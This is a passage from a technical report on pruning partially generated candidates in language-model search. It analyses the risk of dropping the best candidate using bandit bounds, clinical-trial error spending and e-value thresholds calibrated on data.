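Keeping 16 of 64 candidates at random would lose the top scorer 75% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.5 between interim and final scores reduces this to 29%, because the top scorer is usually well above the rest and only has to rank in the top 16 at the check. The share kept matters as much as the correlation. At the same correlation, keeping half loses the top scorer about 10% of the time, and keeping an eighth loses it about half the time.

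Pruning may still be worthwhile despite a 29% chance of false pruning. With a check at a quarter of the length, it uses as many tokens as generating 28 complete candidates. The winner's final score averages about 2.2, compared with 2.0 for best-of-28 and 2.34 for finishing all 64. If the partial score were pure noise, pruning would leave 16 random candidates, and the winner would average only 1.77. Under these assumptions, pruning at this point beats best-of-N with the same number of tokens once the correlation between partial and final scores exceeds about 0.2.

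### An exponential bound

Cheshmi and colleagues give a bound on the same risk. They say that the probability of dropping the top scorer is at most

(N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the eventual top scorer and any other candidate, and σ measures the noise. The top scorer is dropped only if it scores below at least one other candidate at the check. If the noise is independent between candidates and its extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's, the chance of scoring below any given candidate is at most exp(−Δ²/4σ²). Summing this over the other N − 1 candidates gives the bound.

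If the scores add up token by token, the bound also depends on the length of the prefix, τ. Suppose the top scorer gains an average of d per token on its closest rival and each token score has a standard deviation of s. After τ tokens, the average gap is τd, while the standard deviation of each total score is only s√τ. The bound becomes (N − 1) exp(−τd²/4s²), which shrinks exponentially as the prefix gets longer.

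The proof assumes that the expected partial scores rank the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores, and that the eventual top scorer is already ahead in expectation. A solution that starts badly and recovers breaks this assumption.

The bound is also uninformative when candidates are close. With 64 candidates, it falls below 1 only when the gap Δ is more than 4.07 times the noise σ, and below 5% only at 5.3 times. If the gap is twice the noise, the bound is 23, which gives no information because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cheshmi and colleagues recommend checking on separate data that the gap comfortably exceeds the noise, which here would have to mean by a factor of at least four.

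In the 64-candidate calculation, all candidates have the same expected score before the model writes them, so Δ is zero and the bound is 63. The actual risk at a correlation of 0.5 is 29%. The bound is higher partly because it counts the top scorer as lost when a single rival passes it, whereas a program that keeps 16 candidates drops the top scorer only if at least 16 rivals pass it.

### Successive halving

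Fixed-share cuts are also common in best-arm identification, the study of how to find the best of several options with a limited number of noisy measurements. Each option is called an arm and can be measured repeatedly. Successive halving, also called sequential halving, divides the measurement budget equally among the rounds. In each round, it measures all surviving arms equally often and keeps the better half (*Halve-Then-Greedy*, 2026). With 64 arms and 3,840 measurements, there are six rounds of 640 measurements. Each arm gets 10 measurements in the first round, and each of the last two gets 320 in the sixth.

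In *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, Khair and Komiyama (2026) analyse a variant that drops one arm at a time. They measure a problem's difficulty by H, the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior arms, where the gap is an arm's distance from the best. If three inferior arms each have a gap of 1, H is 3. If one gap shrinks to 0.1, H rises to 102, so the program needs roughly 34 times as many measurements for the same reliability.

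The program drops the best arm if it has the lowest average of the s arms that remain. After m measurements of each arm, the probability of this is at most

exp(−m(s − 1)² / (2sσ²H))

where σ² is the variance of one measurement and H covers only the surviving arms. With two arms left and a gap of d, this reduces to exp(−md²/4σ²). That is the term for one rival in the token version of the Cheshmi bound, with measurements in place of tokens.

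When many arms remain, the best one is cut only if it falls below all the others at once, which is much less likely, so early cuts need little evidence. With 64 arms, Khair and Komiyama's schedule makes the first cut when each arm has had about 1/124 of the measurements that each of the last two will have at the final cut, compared with 1/32 in the original schedule. As the number of arms grows, the original schedule's guaranteed rate of error reduction falls to a quarter of the best possible, while the new schedule always achieves at least 11/12. These rates describe the worst case with a very large budget. With ordinary budgets, the new schedule often did better, but in one test its harsher early cuts hurt its performance.

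This supports starting a search with many candidates and making some early cuts, but only if each cut is small. The bound covers dropping one arm at a time. If the program drops 48 of 64 candidates at once, the best one has to score in the top quarter to survive, which is much harder than avoiding last place.

Another difference is that the program can keep measuring an arm until the budget runs out, but scoring a half-written candidate again provides no information about the text still to come. Near-ties, which make H so large, also do less harm in search, because a candidate chosen by mistake scores almost as well as the best one.

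### Efficiency results

Sun and colleagues ran Speculative Rejection on a single GPU, then increased N in best-of-N until its final scores matched those of Speculative Rejection. One GPU could hold 120 complete candidates. With Llama-3-8B and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers and so triggers fewer cuts.

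Sun and colleagues also had a different judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compare answers with those from best-of-120. Speculative Rejection with α = 0.5 won 66.2% of comparisons on average over three models, and best-of-3,840 won 62.9%. But with Mistral-7B, best-of-3,840 did better, by 76.1% to 69.4%. They gave no error bars, citing the cost, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

None of these figures measures the rate of false pruning. The final score reflects both the benefit of starting with more candidates and the harm of dropping good ones, so a large benefit can hide considerable harm. Sun and colleagues could have separated the two with data they already had. To calculate correlations, they scored responses to 100 prompts both partway and at the end, and those scores would show how often a given cut removes the top scorer.

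Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without any loss in performance. Their detailed results do not support the claim that performance was unaffected. The table gives the percentage of SAT-MATH mathematics questions answered correctly with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

| Model and number of candidates | Ordinary beam search | Cut after 32 tokens | After 64 | After 128 |
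|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 56.8 |

Cheshmi and colleagues tested five numbers of candidates, three prefix lengths and two scorers, giving 30 comparisons for each language model on these questions. Early rejection lowered Llama's accuracy in all 30, by 0.3 to 8.1 percentage points, but raised Qwen's in 28. Rejecting candidates later did not reliably help Llama. For example, with the smaller scorer and four candidates, its accuracy was 38.5% when candidates were cut after 64 tokens and 32.2% after 128.

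The gains with Qwen are harder to explain than the losses with Llama. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection frees places for new candidates, but their algorithms keep N/M candidates and extend each one M times with or without early rejection. Early rejection can't be predicting the full-step score better than ordinary beam search, which ranks candidates by that score itself. The full-step score may have been a poor guide to correctness, in which case a rougher version of it could do better. Accuracy alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show which candidates the program dropped or what answers they would have reached.

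Guimarães and Perona compared pruning with best-of-N, using equal compute, on image generators that start from random noise and gradually remove it. Their program begins with eight noise patterns, keeps four at 25% of the process and two at 50%, and finishes those two. This takes as much compute as generating four images in full. On a test of how well images match their prompts, pruning beat best-of-4 with two of the three generators, by 57.4% to 54.2% and 64.5% to 62.9%, and matched it with the third. These scores combine the benefit of extra candidates with the harm of wrong cuts, so we can't tell from them how often the program dropped the best image.

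### Comparison with random pruning

The survival rate, the share of cuts that keep a best candidate, would measure false pruning directly, but it means little unless we know what random pruning would have achieved. Kirin (2026) gives an example in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Kirin made slightly altered copies of the model's internal state during these passes and let each copy, or branch, continue separately. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal states, scored the branches, and at most eight continued after each cut.

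On nine tasks that the probe had not seen in training, a best branch survived 96 of 99 cuts (97%). But in 35 of the 48 tasks in the full experiment, every branch earned the same reward, so any cut would have left a best branch. Only about five tasks could have distinguished the probe from chance, and Kirin concludes that the data can't show that the probe prunes better than chance.

The random rate is easy to calculate. If a cut keeps r of n branches, and k of the n are tied for best, random pruning keeps at least one of those k with probability

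1 − C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Suppose that a cut keeps 8 of 16. With a single best branch, random pruning succeeds 50% of the time. With two it succeeds 77% of the time, and with four, 96%. A survival rate of 97% could therefore be excellent or no better than chance, depending on the number of ties. The same problem arises with easy prompts, where most candidates are correct and almost any cut leaves a correct one.

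Some researchers compare score-based pruning with random pruning. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) replaced the models that judge each stage of a data-analysis task with random choice, at a matched budget. The average quality of the results fell, and it fell further when a larger share of candidates was dropped. *Prune as You Generate* (2026) tested a method that discards about half of a model's attempts during training. It outperformed random pruning on every dataset, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. But this comparison is not standard practice, and *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) notes that the field has no standardized evaluation protocol.

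If pruning on the partial score beats random pruning, the score carries some information, but pruning may still not be worth doing. Kirin tested both in a later experiment with 180 hard logic questions. The model started six answers to each question. After 80 tokens the probe chose two to continue, and it then chose one of the two finished answers. The final choice was correct for 45.6% of the questions, which was better than 95% of random prunings at the same budget.

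Finishing three answers and using the same probe to choose among them gave 40.6%. The 5-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 12.2, so pruning may have helped a good deal or hurt slightly. Pruning also used more tokens, 868 per question compared with 814, because the model had to begin six answers to finish two.

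## Budgeting the risk over repeated checks

The calculation with 64 candidates used a single check. Most pruning programs make several, and each one is another chance to drop the best candidate. Clinical trial statisticians face the same problem with interim analyses, and they deal with it by fixing a total error probability before the trial begins and dividing it among the analyses.

### How repeated analyses raise the error rate

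Suppose a trial compares two treatments that are equally effective. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how this chance grows if investigators repeat the test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. For equally spaced tests, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of a false discovery as 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

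Five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one false discovery. The chance is lower for five successive analyses because they share most of their data. The results of the fourth and fifth analyses have a correlation of √(4/5) = 0.89 by the √t formula, so they tend to be wrong together. Successive pruning checks overlap in the same way, so their combined risk is also lower than it would be if they were independent.

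Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a useless treatment. With 143 patients in each arm, 45 had succeeded in one arm and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the arms were about two and a half times as large, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

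When Pocock surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 investigators said they analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

The simplest correction is to use a stricter level at every analysis. For five analyses and a total error of 5%, the Pocock boundary requires a p-value below 0.0158 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is much stricter at first and relaxes later. With five analyses, the test statistic has to exceed 2.04/√t, where t is the information fraction, so the running total has to pass the same threshold at every analysis, however little data there is. The Peto rule, a third option described by Ciolino and colleagues, requires p < 0.001 at every interim analysis and p < 0.05 at the end.

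| Analysis | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

The choice of boundary can decide the result of a trial. Pocock applies the constant boundary to a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on a three-drug combination and 23 of 67 on two of the same drugs. The p-value at the fifth and last analysis was 0.039, which misses the Pocock level, and he calls the result interesting but inconclusive. The same data would have narrowly passed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Investigators therefore have to choose the boundary before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

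### Error spending

Both boundaries assume that the investigators know how many analyses there will be and how far apart. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement with a spending function, which states how much of the total error the trial may have used by each information fraction. It starts at 0, never falls, and reaches the total, α, when t = 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a function that behaves approximately like the Pocock boundary:

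α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

and one that behaves like O'Brien–Fleming:

2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

where z is 1.96 for a total of 5%. Halfway through the trial, the first function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.6.

At each analysis, the investigators set the critical value so that the probability of crossing it for the first time equals the newly released error. A trial can cross its boundary for the first time only once, so the total error is the sum of these probabilities. *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses* uses this sum to recalculate critical values while a trial is running. If an analysis planned for 50% of the information happens at 53%, the investigators evaluate the function at 0.53. They lose the guarantee if the timing depends on the treatment results, for example if they bring an analysis forward because the data look promising.

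Spending more of the allowed false-positive risk at early checks makes it easier to stop early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke. Its spending function allowed it to stop at p < 0.0125 after a quarter of the patients had been followed up. At that check, with 174 of 690 patients, the p-value was 0.004 and the trial ended. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a p-value below 0.0001, so the trial would have continued.

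### Spending the risk of a miss

For pruning, the error to control is a miss. Beta-spending divides the permitted probability of a miss, β, among the analyses in the same way. SHINE, a stroke trial of intensive blood sugar control, was designed for 1,400 patients and four interim analyses. According to Ciolino and colleagues, the investigators would consider stopping for futility if the p-value was at least 0.949 after about 500 patients, 0.896 after 700, 0.652 after 900 and 0.293 after 1,100. The trial could therefore stop at the first analysis only if the two groups had almost identical results, but by the last it could stop even with a modest difference between them, because that difference was unlikely to become significant. SHINE stopped at the fourth analysis. In the final results, 20.5% of patients with intensive control and 21.6% with standard control had good outcomes.

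Choodari-Oskooei, Parmar and colleagues (2013) tighten the requirement in a similar way in *Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates*. In one of their three-stage designs, the death rate on the new treatment must be below 100% of the control group's rate at the first analysis, 92% at the second and 84% at the third. They also give each stage its own power. A two-stage trial with 95% power at the first stage and 90% at the second has an overall power of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. This calculation assumes the stages are independent, but if both measure the same outcome, they share data and the true power is somewhat higher.

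Investigators must obey a binding futility rule but may continue a trial despite a non-binding one. Only a binding rule lets them relax the success boundary slightly, because it will end some trials that would otherwise have produced false discoveries. SHINE's rule was non-binding, whereas a pruning program's rule is effectively binding.

### Conditional power and stochastic curtailment

Another way to decide on futility is to calculate conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far. Statisticians call stopping on this basis stochastic curtailment. If the interim statistic is Z and the final statistic must exceed 1.96, the conditional power is

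Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

where θ is the final statistic that the investigators would expect on average under an assumed treatment effect. Ciolino and colleagues say that investigators usually treat a trial as futile when this probability is below 10% or 20%.

Conditional power depends heavily on the assumed effect. Suppose a trial designed for 90% power is halfway through and the interim Z-score is 0.5. If the remaining patients benefit as much as the investigators hoped, the conditional power is 51%. It is 4% if the weak trend so far continues, and 1% if the treatment has no effect. The forecast that ended LUME-Lung 2 used the current trend.

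Lan, Simon and Halperin proved in 1982 that stochastic curtailment has a limited cost if the investigators use the originally planned effect. Let β be the probability of a miss without early stopping, and suppose the investigators stop whenever conditional power falls below c. The probability of a miss is then at most

β / (1 − c)

To see why, suppose the planned effect is real. At least a fraction 1 − c of the trials stopped for futility would have failed anyway. Those failures and the failures among trials that continue make up the original β, so stopping can raise the probability of a miss by a factor of at most 1/(1 − c). With β = 10% and c = 20%, that probability rises to at most 12.5%, however many times the investigators look.

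The proof assumes only that the conditional probabilities are correct, so it holds regardless of how the looks are spaced or how closely their results are correlated. The same reasoning works for pruning.

### A budget for false pruning

The following derivation is this report's own and applies error spending to the first meaning of false pruning, the loss of the eventual top scorer.

A model starts N candidates, and the program drops some at each check without branching. At a given check, let p be the probability that a particular candidate will finish as the top scorer, given all the scores so far. Assume these probabilities are calibrated, so 3% of the candidates with p = 3% turn out to be top scorers.

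Only one candidate can be the top scorer. The chance that a cut removes it, given the scores so far, is therefore the sum of p over the dropped candidates. Averaging over all the scores that might have occurred gives

P(top scorer lost at check k) = expected sum of p over the candidates dropped at check k

The program can lose the top scorer only once, so the probabilities for the separate checks add up to the total probability of losing it. If the program never drops more than β₁ of probability at the first check, β₂ at the second, and so on, then

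P(top scorer lost at any check) ≤ β₁ + β₂ + … + β_K

Candidates' scores may be correlated in any way. The program can also look at the scores before deciding when to run a check, because p already takes those scores into account. A spending function in a trial does not allow this. The program can carry unused budget forward as long as the running total stays within the limit.

To estimate p, a researcher could let every candidate finish on a set of practice prompts and fit a model that forecasts final scores from partial ones. At each check, the program would draw a possible final score for every surviving candidate and record which candidate scored highest. After a few thousand draws, a candidate's estimated p is the share in which it scored highest. This ignores the chance that the true top scorer has already been pruned, so the estimates are slightly too high and the program prunes slightly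 too few candidates.

Calibration is the weak point. If the true probabilities among dropped candidates are twice the estimates, a 10% budget permits a 20% loss. This can happen even when the estimates are right on average, because the program drops the candidates with the lowest estimates, which will include many underestimates. A researcher should therefore check calibration among the candidates the program would drop, separately for easy and hard prompts.

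### How many candidates the budget lets a program drop

The budget makes the size of the cut depend on the prompt. Here are invented probabilities for eight candidates on each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Probability of being the top scorer, in % |
|---|---|
| A | 60, 25, 10, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| B | 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 8 |

With a budget of 2.5% for this check, the program can drop the last four candidates on prompt A, which together have a 2% chance of containing the top scorer. On prompt B it can't drop any. A fixed-share cut that dropped half the candidates at each check would drop the same four on prompt A but would have a 41% chance of losing the top scorer on prompt B.

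To compare full schedules, we return to the normal model with 64 candidates, in which the correlation between partial and final scores is √t. Suppose the program checks at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the full length and has a total risk budget of 10%. One schedule allocates 2.5% to each check, and the other allocates 0.5%, 1.5%, 3% and 5%. For simplicity, we set each cut-off score so that the top scorer's chance of falling below it equals the risk allocated to that check. This keeps the total risk of losing the top scorer at or below 10% on average. The table gives the largest average number of candidates that could remain.

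| Check, as share of length | Even budget | Candidates left | Late budget | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 58 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 36 | 1.5% | 40 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 22 | 3% | 21 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 12 | 5% | 9 |

With the budget split evenly across the checks, the program still drops only about 23% of the candidates at the first check, but nearly half of the survivors at the last, because the same amount of probability covers more candidates once the scores are informative. If the scores carried no information, each candidate would have a p of 1/64, or 1.6%, and the program could drop only one.

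Buvanesh and colleagues' search method drops a quarter of the remaining candidates at every check. From 64 candidates, it would leave 48, 36, 27 and then about 20. Under the normal model, it would closely match the even budget for two checks and then keep more candidates than necessary.

The even schedule saves at least 43% of the tokens and the late schedule at least 40%. The late schedule leaves more of the risk for later checks because early estimates of p are the hardest to trust. If the true probabilities at the first check were twice the estimated ones, the even schedule would exceed its budget by 2.5 percentage points and the late schedule by 0.5.

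### The cost of waiting

Cutting a candidate saves only the text the model has not yet written, so waiting for better scores reduces the saving. The next table uses the same normal model, with the full 10% spent at a single check.

| Time of the check | Candidates dropped | Tokens saved | Saving if cost grows with length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 36% | 43% |
| 40% | 66% | 40% | 56% |
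| 60% | 81% | 32% | 52% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% | 33% |

The best time for a single check is somewhat before the middle. One check at 40% of the length saves almost as many tokens as the four checks did. Ashby and Machin report a similar pattern in trials, where going from one analysis to two brings large gains, but planning more than five has little point unless the investigators expect an extremely large difference.

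The last column matters for long answers because later tokens require more computation than earlier ones. To write each token, a standard language model compares it with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. Park, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Funnel of Thoughts* that pruning saved about half of the attention computation but only 28.8% of the total, because much of the other work takes the same computation for every token. The true saving therefore lies between the last two columns, and the best time for a single check is slightly later than it would be if every token took equal computation.

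Memory is a stronger argument for fixed-share cuts, because a probability budget might free a lot of memory on one prompt and none on the next. The problem is smaller at the start, when candidates are short and take up less memory. Cheshmi and colleagues therefore process more candidates at once for the first part of each step and fewer when completing it. Speculative Rejection fills the memory from the start, so it can't delay its cuts until the scores are more reliable.

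A program could combine the two rules by dropping candidates within the probability budget and, if memory still ran out, dropping more and recording the extra probability. The guarantee would no longer hold at 10%, but the operator would know how much risk the memory limit had added and on which prompts.

### Experiments on pruning schedules

Several experiments from 2026 vary the timing or severity of cuts, but none of them sets a limit on false pruning. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* looked for the best share of candidates to keep at a single check. It scored them with a small trained module, added to the language model, that reads the model's internal state. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best share was between a quarter and a half when the check came after 2,048 tokens, and between an eighth and a sixth after 4,096.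 This agrees with the budget calculation, in which later scores justify larger cuts.

The best share of candidates to keep also fell as total compute grew. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with a check after 512 tokens, it fell from about 1/8 with 24,000 tokens to about 1/16 with 195,000. A program that starts more candidates can drop a larger share and still have several good ones left. In the formula the study fitted to these results, doubling the length of the text at the check raises the number of candidates per survivor by about 32%. The formula also predicts that the best share to keep is much larger when answers are longer, but this prediction rests on only two sets of questions, which differ in subject as well as length.

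Park and colleagues compared schedules with three checks. Their models wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the program returned the most common answer. At each check, the program saved the answers of finished solutions for the vote, ranked the unfinished ones by how often they used hesitation words such as "Wait" and "perhaps", and dropped those that used them most often. Without pruning, the vote was correct for 3,397 of 3,600 model-problem pairs. The table shows how pruning changed that number.

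| Checks, in thousands of tokens | Keep 50% each time | Keep 67% | Keep 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12 | −17 | +1 | +3 |
| 6, 10, 14 | −8 | +4 | +6 |
| 6, 11, 16 | +2 | +7 | +2 |
| 8, 12, 16 | −2 | +4 | +5 |

The earliest schedule did worst when the program dropped half of the unfinished candidates each time. When it dropped a smaller share, the timing made almost no difference. Even the largest loss was only 17 cases, or 0.5 percentage points.

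This experiment was not very sensitive to bad cuts. Five sixths of the cases came from a relatively easy problem set, and a majority vote can lose many correct candidates without changing its answer. In a separate test with the standard schedule (checks at 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens, keeping 67%), random pruning scored 94.38% and pruning on hesitation words scored 94.47%. Best-of-N depends on a single candidate, so a badly timed cut would probably do more damage there.

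*Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026) reports a case where early cuts clearly hurt. The generator builds each sample in a few steps, and the program makes its first cut a quarter of the way through and keeps only one candidate from the midpoint. In the larger of two comparisons, with four steps, pruning scored 1,013 on a measure where lower is better, while finishing every candidate scored 576. With 32 steps, the scores were 121 and 102. The cuts came at the same fractions of the process in both cases, but with four steps the program made its first cut after only one step.

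Adding checks seems to matter less than placing them well. Park and colleagues tried 340 schedules with one to five checks, and the most accurate on their mathematics problems used only two, at 4,000 and 14,000 tokens. It gained 13 cases over no pruning, compared with 4 for their standard three-check schedule, and saved about as much attention computation as that schedule. Some of its lead is probably luck, since it was selected as the best of 340.

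Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, pruned whole search runs instead of single answers. In each run, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program to improve its score on a mathematical problem, such as packing circles into a square. The runs used different rules for choosing which earlier program to rewrite. After part of the budget, the system stopped the weakest runs and gave their remaining compute to the others. With the same total budget, this did better than using one randomly chosen rule throughout or running several rules without pruning. Early progress is a good guide here because a run keeps the best program it has found, so its score can't fall later, whereas one wrong line can still ruin a half-written answer.

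## Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The probability budget limits the risk of losing the top scorer only if the program's forecasts are calibrated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) works with any scorer, calibrated or not, and limits a different error, the false-alarm rate. This is the probability of dropping a candidate that would have turned out correct. The method finds a score threshold that keeps this rate below a chosen level, however many checks the program makes.

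They designed it for agents, which are language models that carry out a task as a series of actions, such as searching for a document or running code. A scorer rates the work after each action.

### Testing whether a candidate will succeed

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis, such as that a drug does not work, only if the evidence against it is strong enough. E-valuator's null hypothesis is that the candidate will turn out to be correct. False pruning is therefore a type I error, the kind that sequential tests control most directly.

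Correct and incorrect candidates tend to receive different sequences of scores. After each step t, the program computes the density ratio

M_t = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far)

where p₀ is the probability density of those scores among candidates that end wrong, and p₁ is the density among candidates that end correct. The ratio starts at 1, and the program drops the candidate if it rises above a threshold.

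In an invented example, a scorer rates each step either low or high. It gives a low rating to 20% of steps in correct candidates and 60% of steps in incorrect ones, independently of the other steps. Each low rating multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high rating multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Three low ratings in a row bring it to 27. The method does not assume independent steps, because it uses the density of the whole sequence.

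### Ville's inequality

For a correct candidate in this example, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The expected next value of the ratio therefore equals its current value, so the ratio is a martingale. This is true of any density ratio, because when we average p₀/p₁ over outcomes that occur with probability p₁, the p₁ terms cancel and leave the sum of p₀, which is 1.

A test martingale is a non-negative process that starts at 1 and is a martingale if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a non-negative process that never exceeds a test martingale, so every test martingale is also an e-process. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes a test martingale as the wealth of a sceptic who bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the sceptic can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence against it.

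Ville's inequality limits how often the sceptic gets rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any step) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches 1/α. Their expected wealth is still at most 1. If they reach 1/α with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least p/α to the expected wealth, so p can't exceed α. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously.

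With α = 10%, the threshold is 10. The program can check after every step, or use the scores to decide when to check, without dividing α among the checks as error spending requires.

Ville's inequality allows for an unlimited number of steps, so the threshold is stricter than necessary for short answers. In the example with low and high ratings, a threshold of 10 on five-step answers drops 2.7% of correct candidates and 48% of incorrect ones. A threshold of 5 drops 71% of incorrect candidates and 7.8% of correct ones, still within the 10% limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact version of the inequality for a fixed maximum number of steps. A researcher who can compute its terms can use a threshold below 1/α.

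### Estimated ratios

In practice, nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a simple classifier for each step, which takes the scores so far and predicts the probability g that the candidate will end correct. If π is the overall share of correct candidates, Bayes' rule gives

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if half of all candidates are correct and g = 0.1, the ratio is 9.

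Ville's inequality does not hold for these estimates. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut point out in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) that an estimated ratio can average more than 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In the invented example, suppose correct candidates actually get low ratings 25% of the time, but the program still uses multipliers of 3 and 0.5. The average multiplier is then 1.125, and after 20 steps the expected ratio is 10.5. The limit on false alarms rises in proportion, from 10% to a useless 105%.

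Sadhuka and colleagues tested the 1/α threshold on estimated ratios, using a variant that lowers the threshold by a random amount at the last step. This variant exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on four of six datasets.

### Calibrating the threshold

E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from data:

1. Researchers collect candidates, score their steps and record which ones end correct. They use half of these candidates to estimate the ratios.
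2. For each correct candidate in the other half, they record the highest value that its ratio reaches at any step.
3. They sort these maxima and choose one near the top as the threshold.

A correct candidate triggers a false alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so this one number accounts for every check. The ideal threshold is the value that only a share α of all correct candidates would exceed. Because the sample may be unrepresentative, Sadhuka and colleagues add a safety margin. From n sorted maxima they take the kth smallest, where k is the smallest number for which

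P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ

The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below the ideal threshold. Each maximum does so with probability at most 1 − α, so the probability that k or more do is at most δ. The false-alarm rate is thus at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Averaged over possible calibration samples, the rate is at most α + δ.

This argument works for any statistic, so the guarantee holds even when the ratio is estimated badly, though the program then catches fewer incorrect candidates.

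The procedure needs enough data that (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Otherwise even the largest maximum might be too low, and the program sets the threshold to infinity and drops nothing. Sadhuka and colleagues give nine tenths of the permitted rate to α and one tenth to δ. For a 10% target, α is 9% and δ is 1%. Then n must be at least 49 for 0.91ⁿ to fall below 0.01.

| Target false-alarm rate | α | δ | Minimum number of correct candidates |
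|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 116 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 765 |

If a model is right half the time, researchers need about 200 labelled candidates for a 10% target, because they use half to estimate the ratios and half of the rest are incorrect. More data makes the threshold less conservative. The threshold is the largest of the maxima when there are 49, but the 192nd smallest when there are 200, so that 4% of them exceed it.

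*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a separate threshold for each of an agent's first six rounds. Ruan and colleagues warn that guarantees for single checks do not determine the share of successful runs kept overall. Two checks that each keep 98% of successful runs keep 98% overall if they drop the same runs, but only 96% if they drop different ones. They therefore try 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted loss among the rounds, choose the best on validation data and, if they need a guarantee, test it on new runs. Certifying with 95% confidence that at least 98% of successful runs survive takes at least 149 successful runs. Raising the certified survival rate to 99% takes at least 299.

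The token savings depended heavily on how the loss was divided among the rounds. With Qwen-2.5-7B in a crafting game and a survival target of 90%, the best division saved 60% of the tokens, a single check saved 40%, and an equal division among the six rounds saved 8%. The equal division probably saved so little because each of its six thresholds needed its own safety margin.

### Why calibrated scores do not control false alarms

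The simpler rule of dropping any candidate whose probability of ending correct falls below 10% does not keep the false-alarm rate below 10%, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%. Out of 100,000 candidates, 99,000 have a score of 0.005 and 1,000 have a score of 0.5. Because the scores are calibrated, 495 candidates in the first group and 500 in the second are correct. A program that drops every candidate scoring below 0.01 drops the whole first group, so it loses 495 of the 995 correct candidates, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

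Calibration describes the fraction of candidates with a given score that are correct, while the false-alarm rate is the fraction of correct candidates that the program drops. Each dropped candidate is very unlikely to be correct, but the program drops so many that they include half of the correct ones. The probability budget avoids this problem by limiting the sum of the dropped candidates' probabilities. To limit the false-alarm rate this way, the program would have to divide that sum by the expected total number of correct candidates.

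### Results on six datasets

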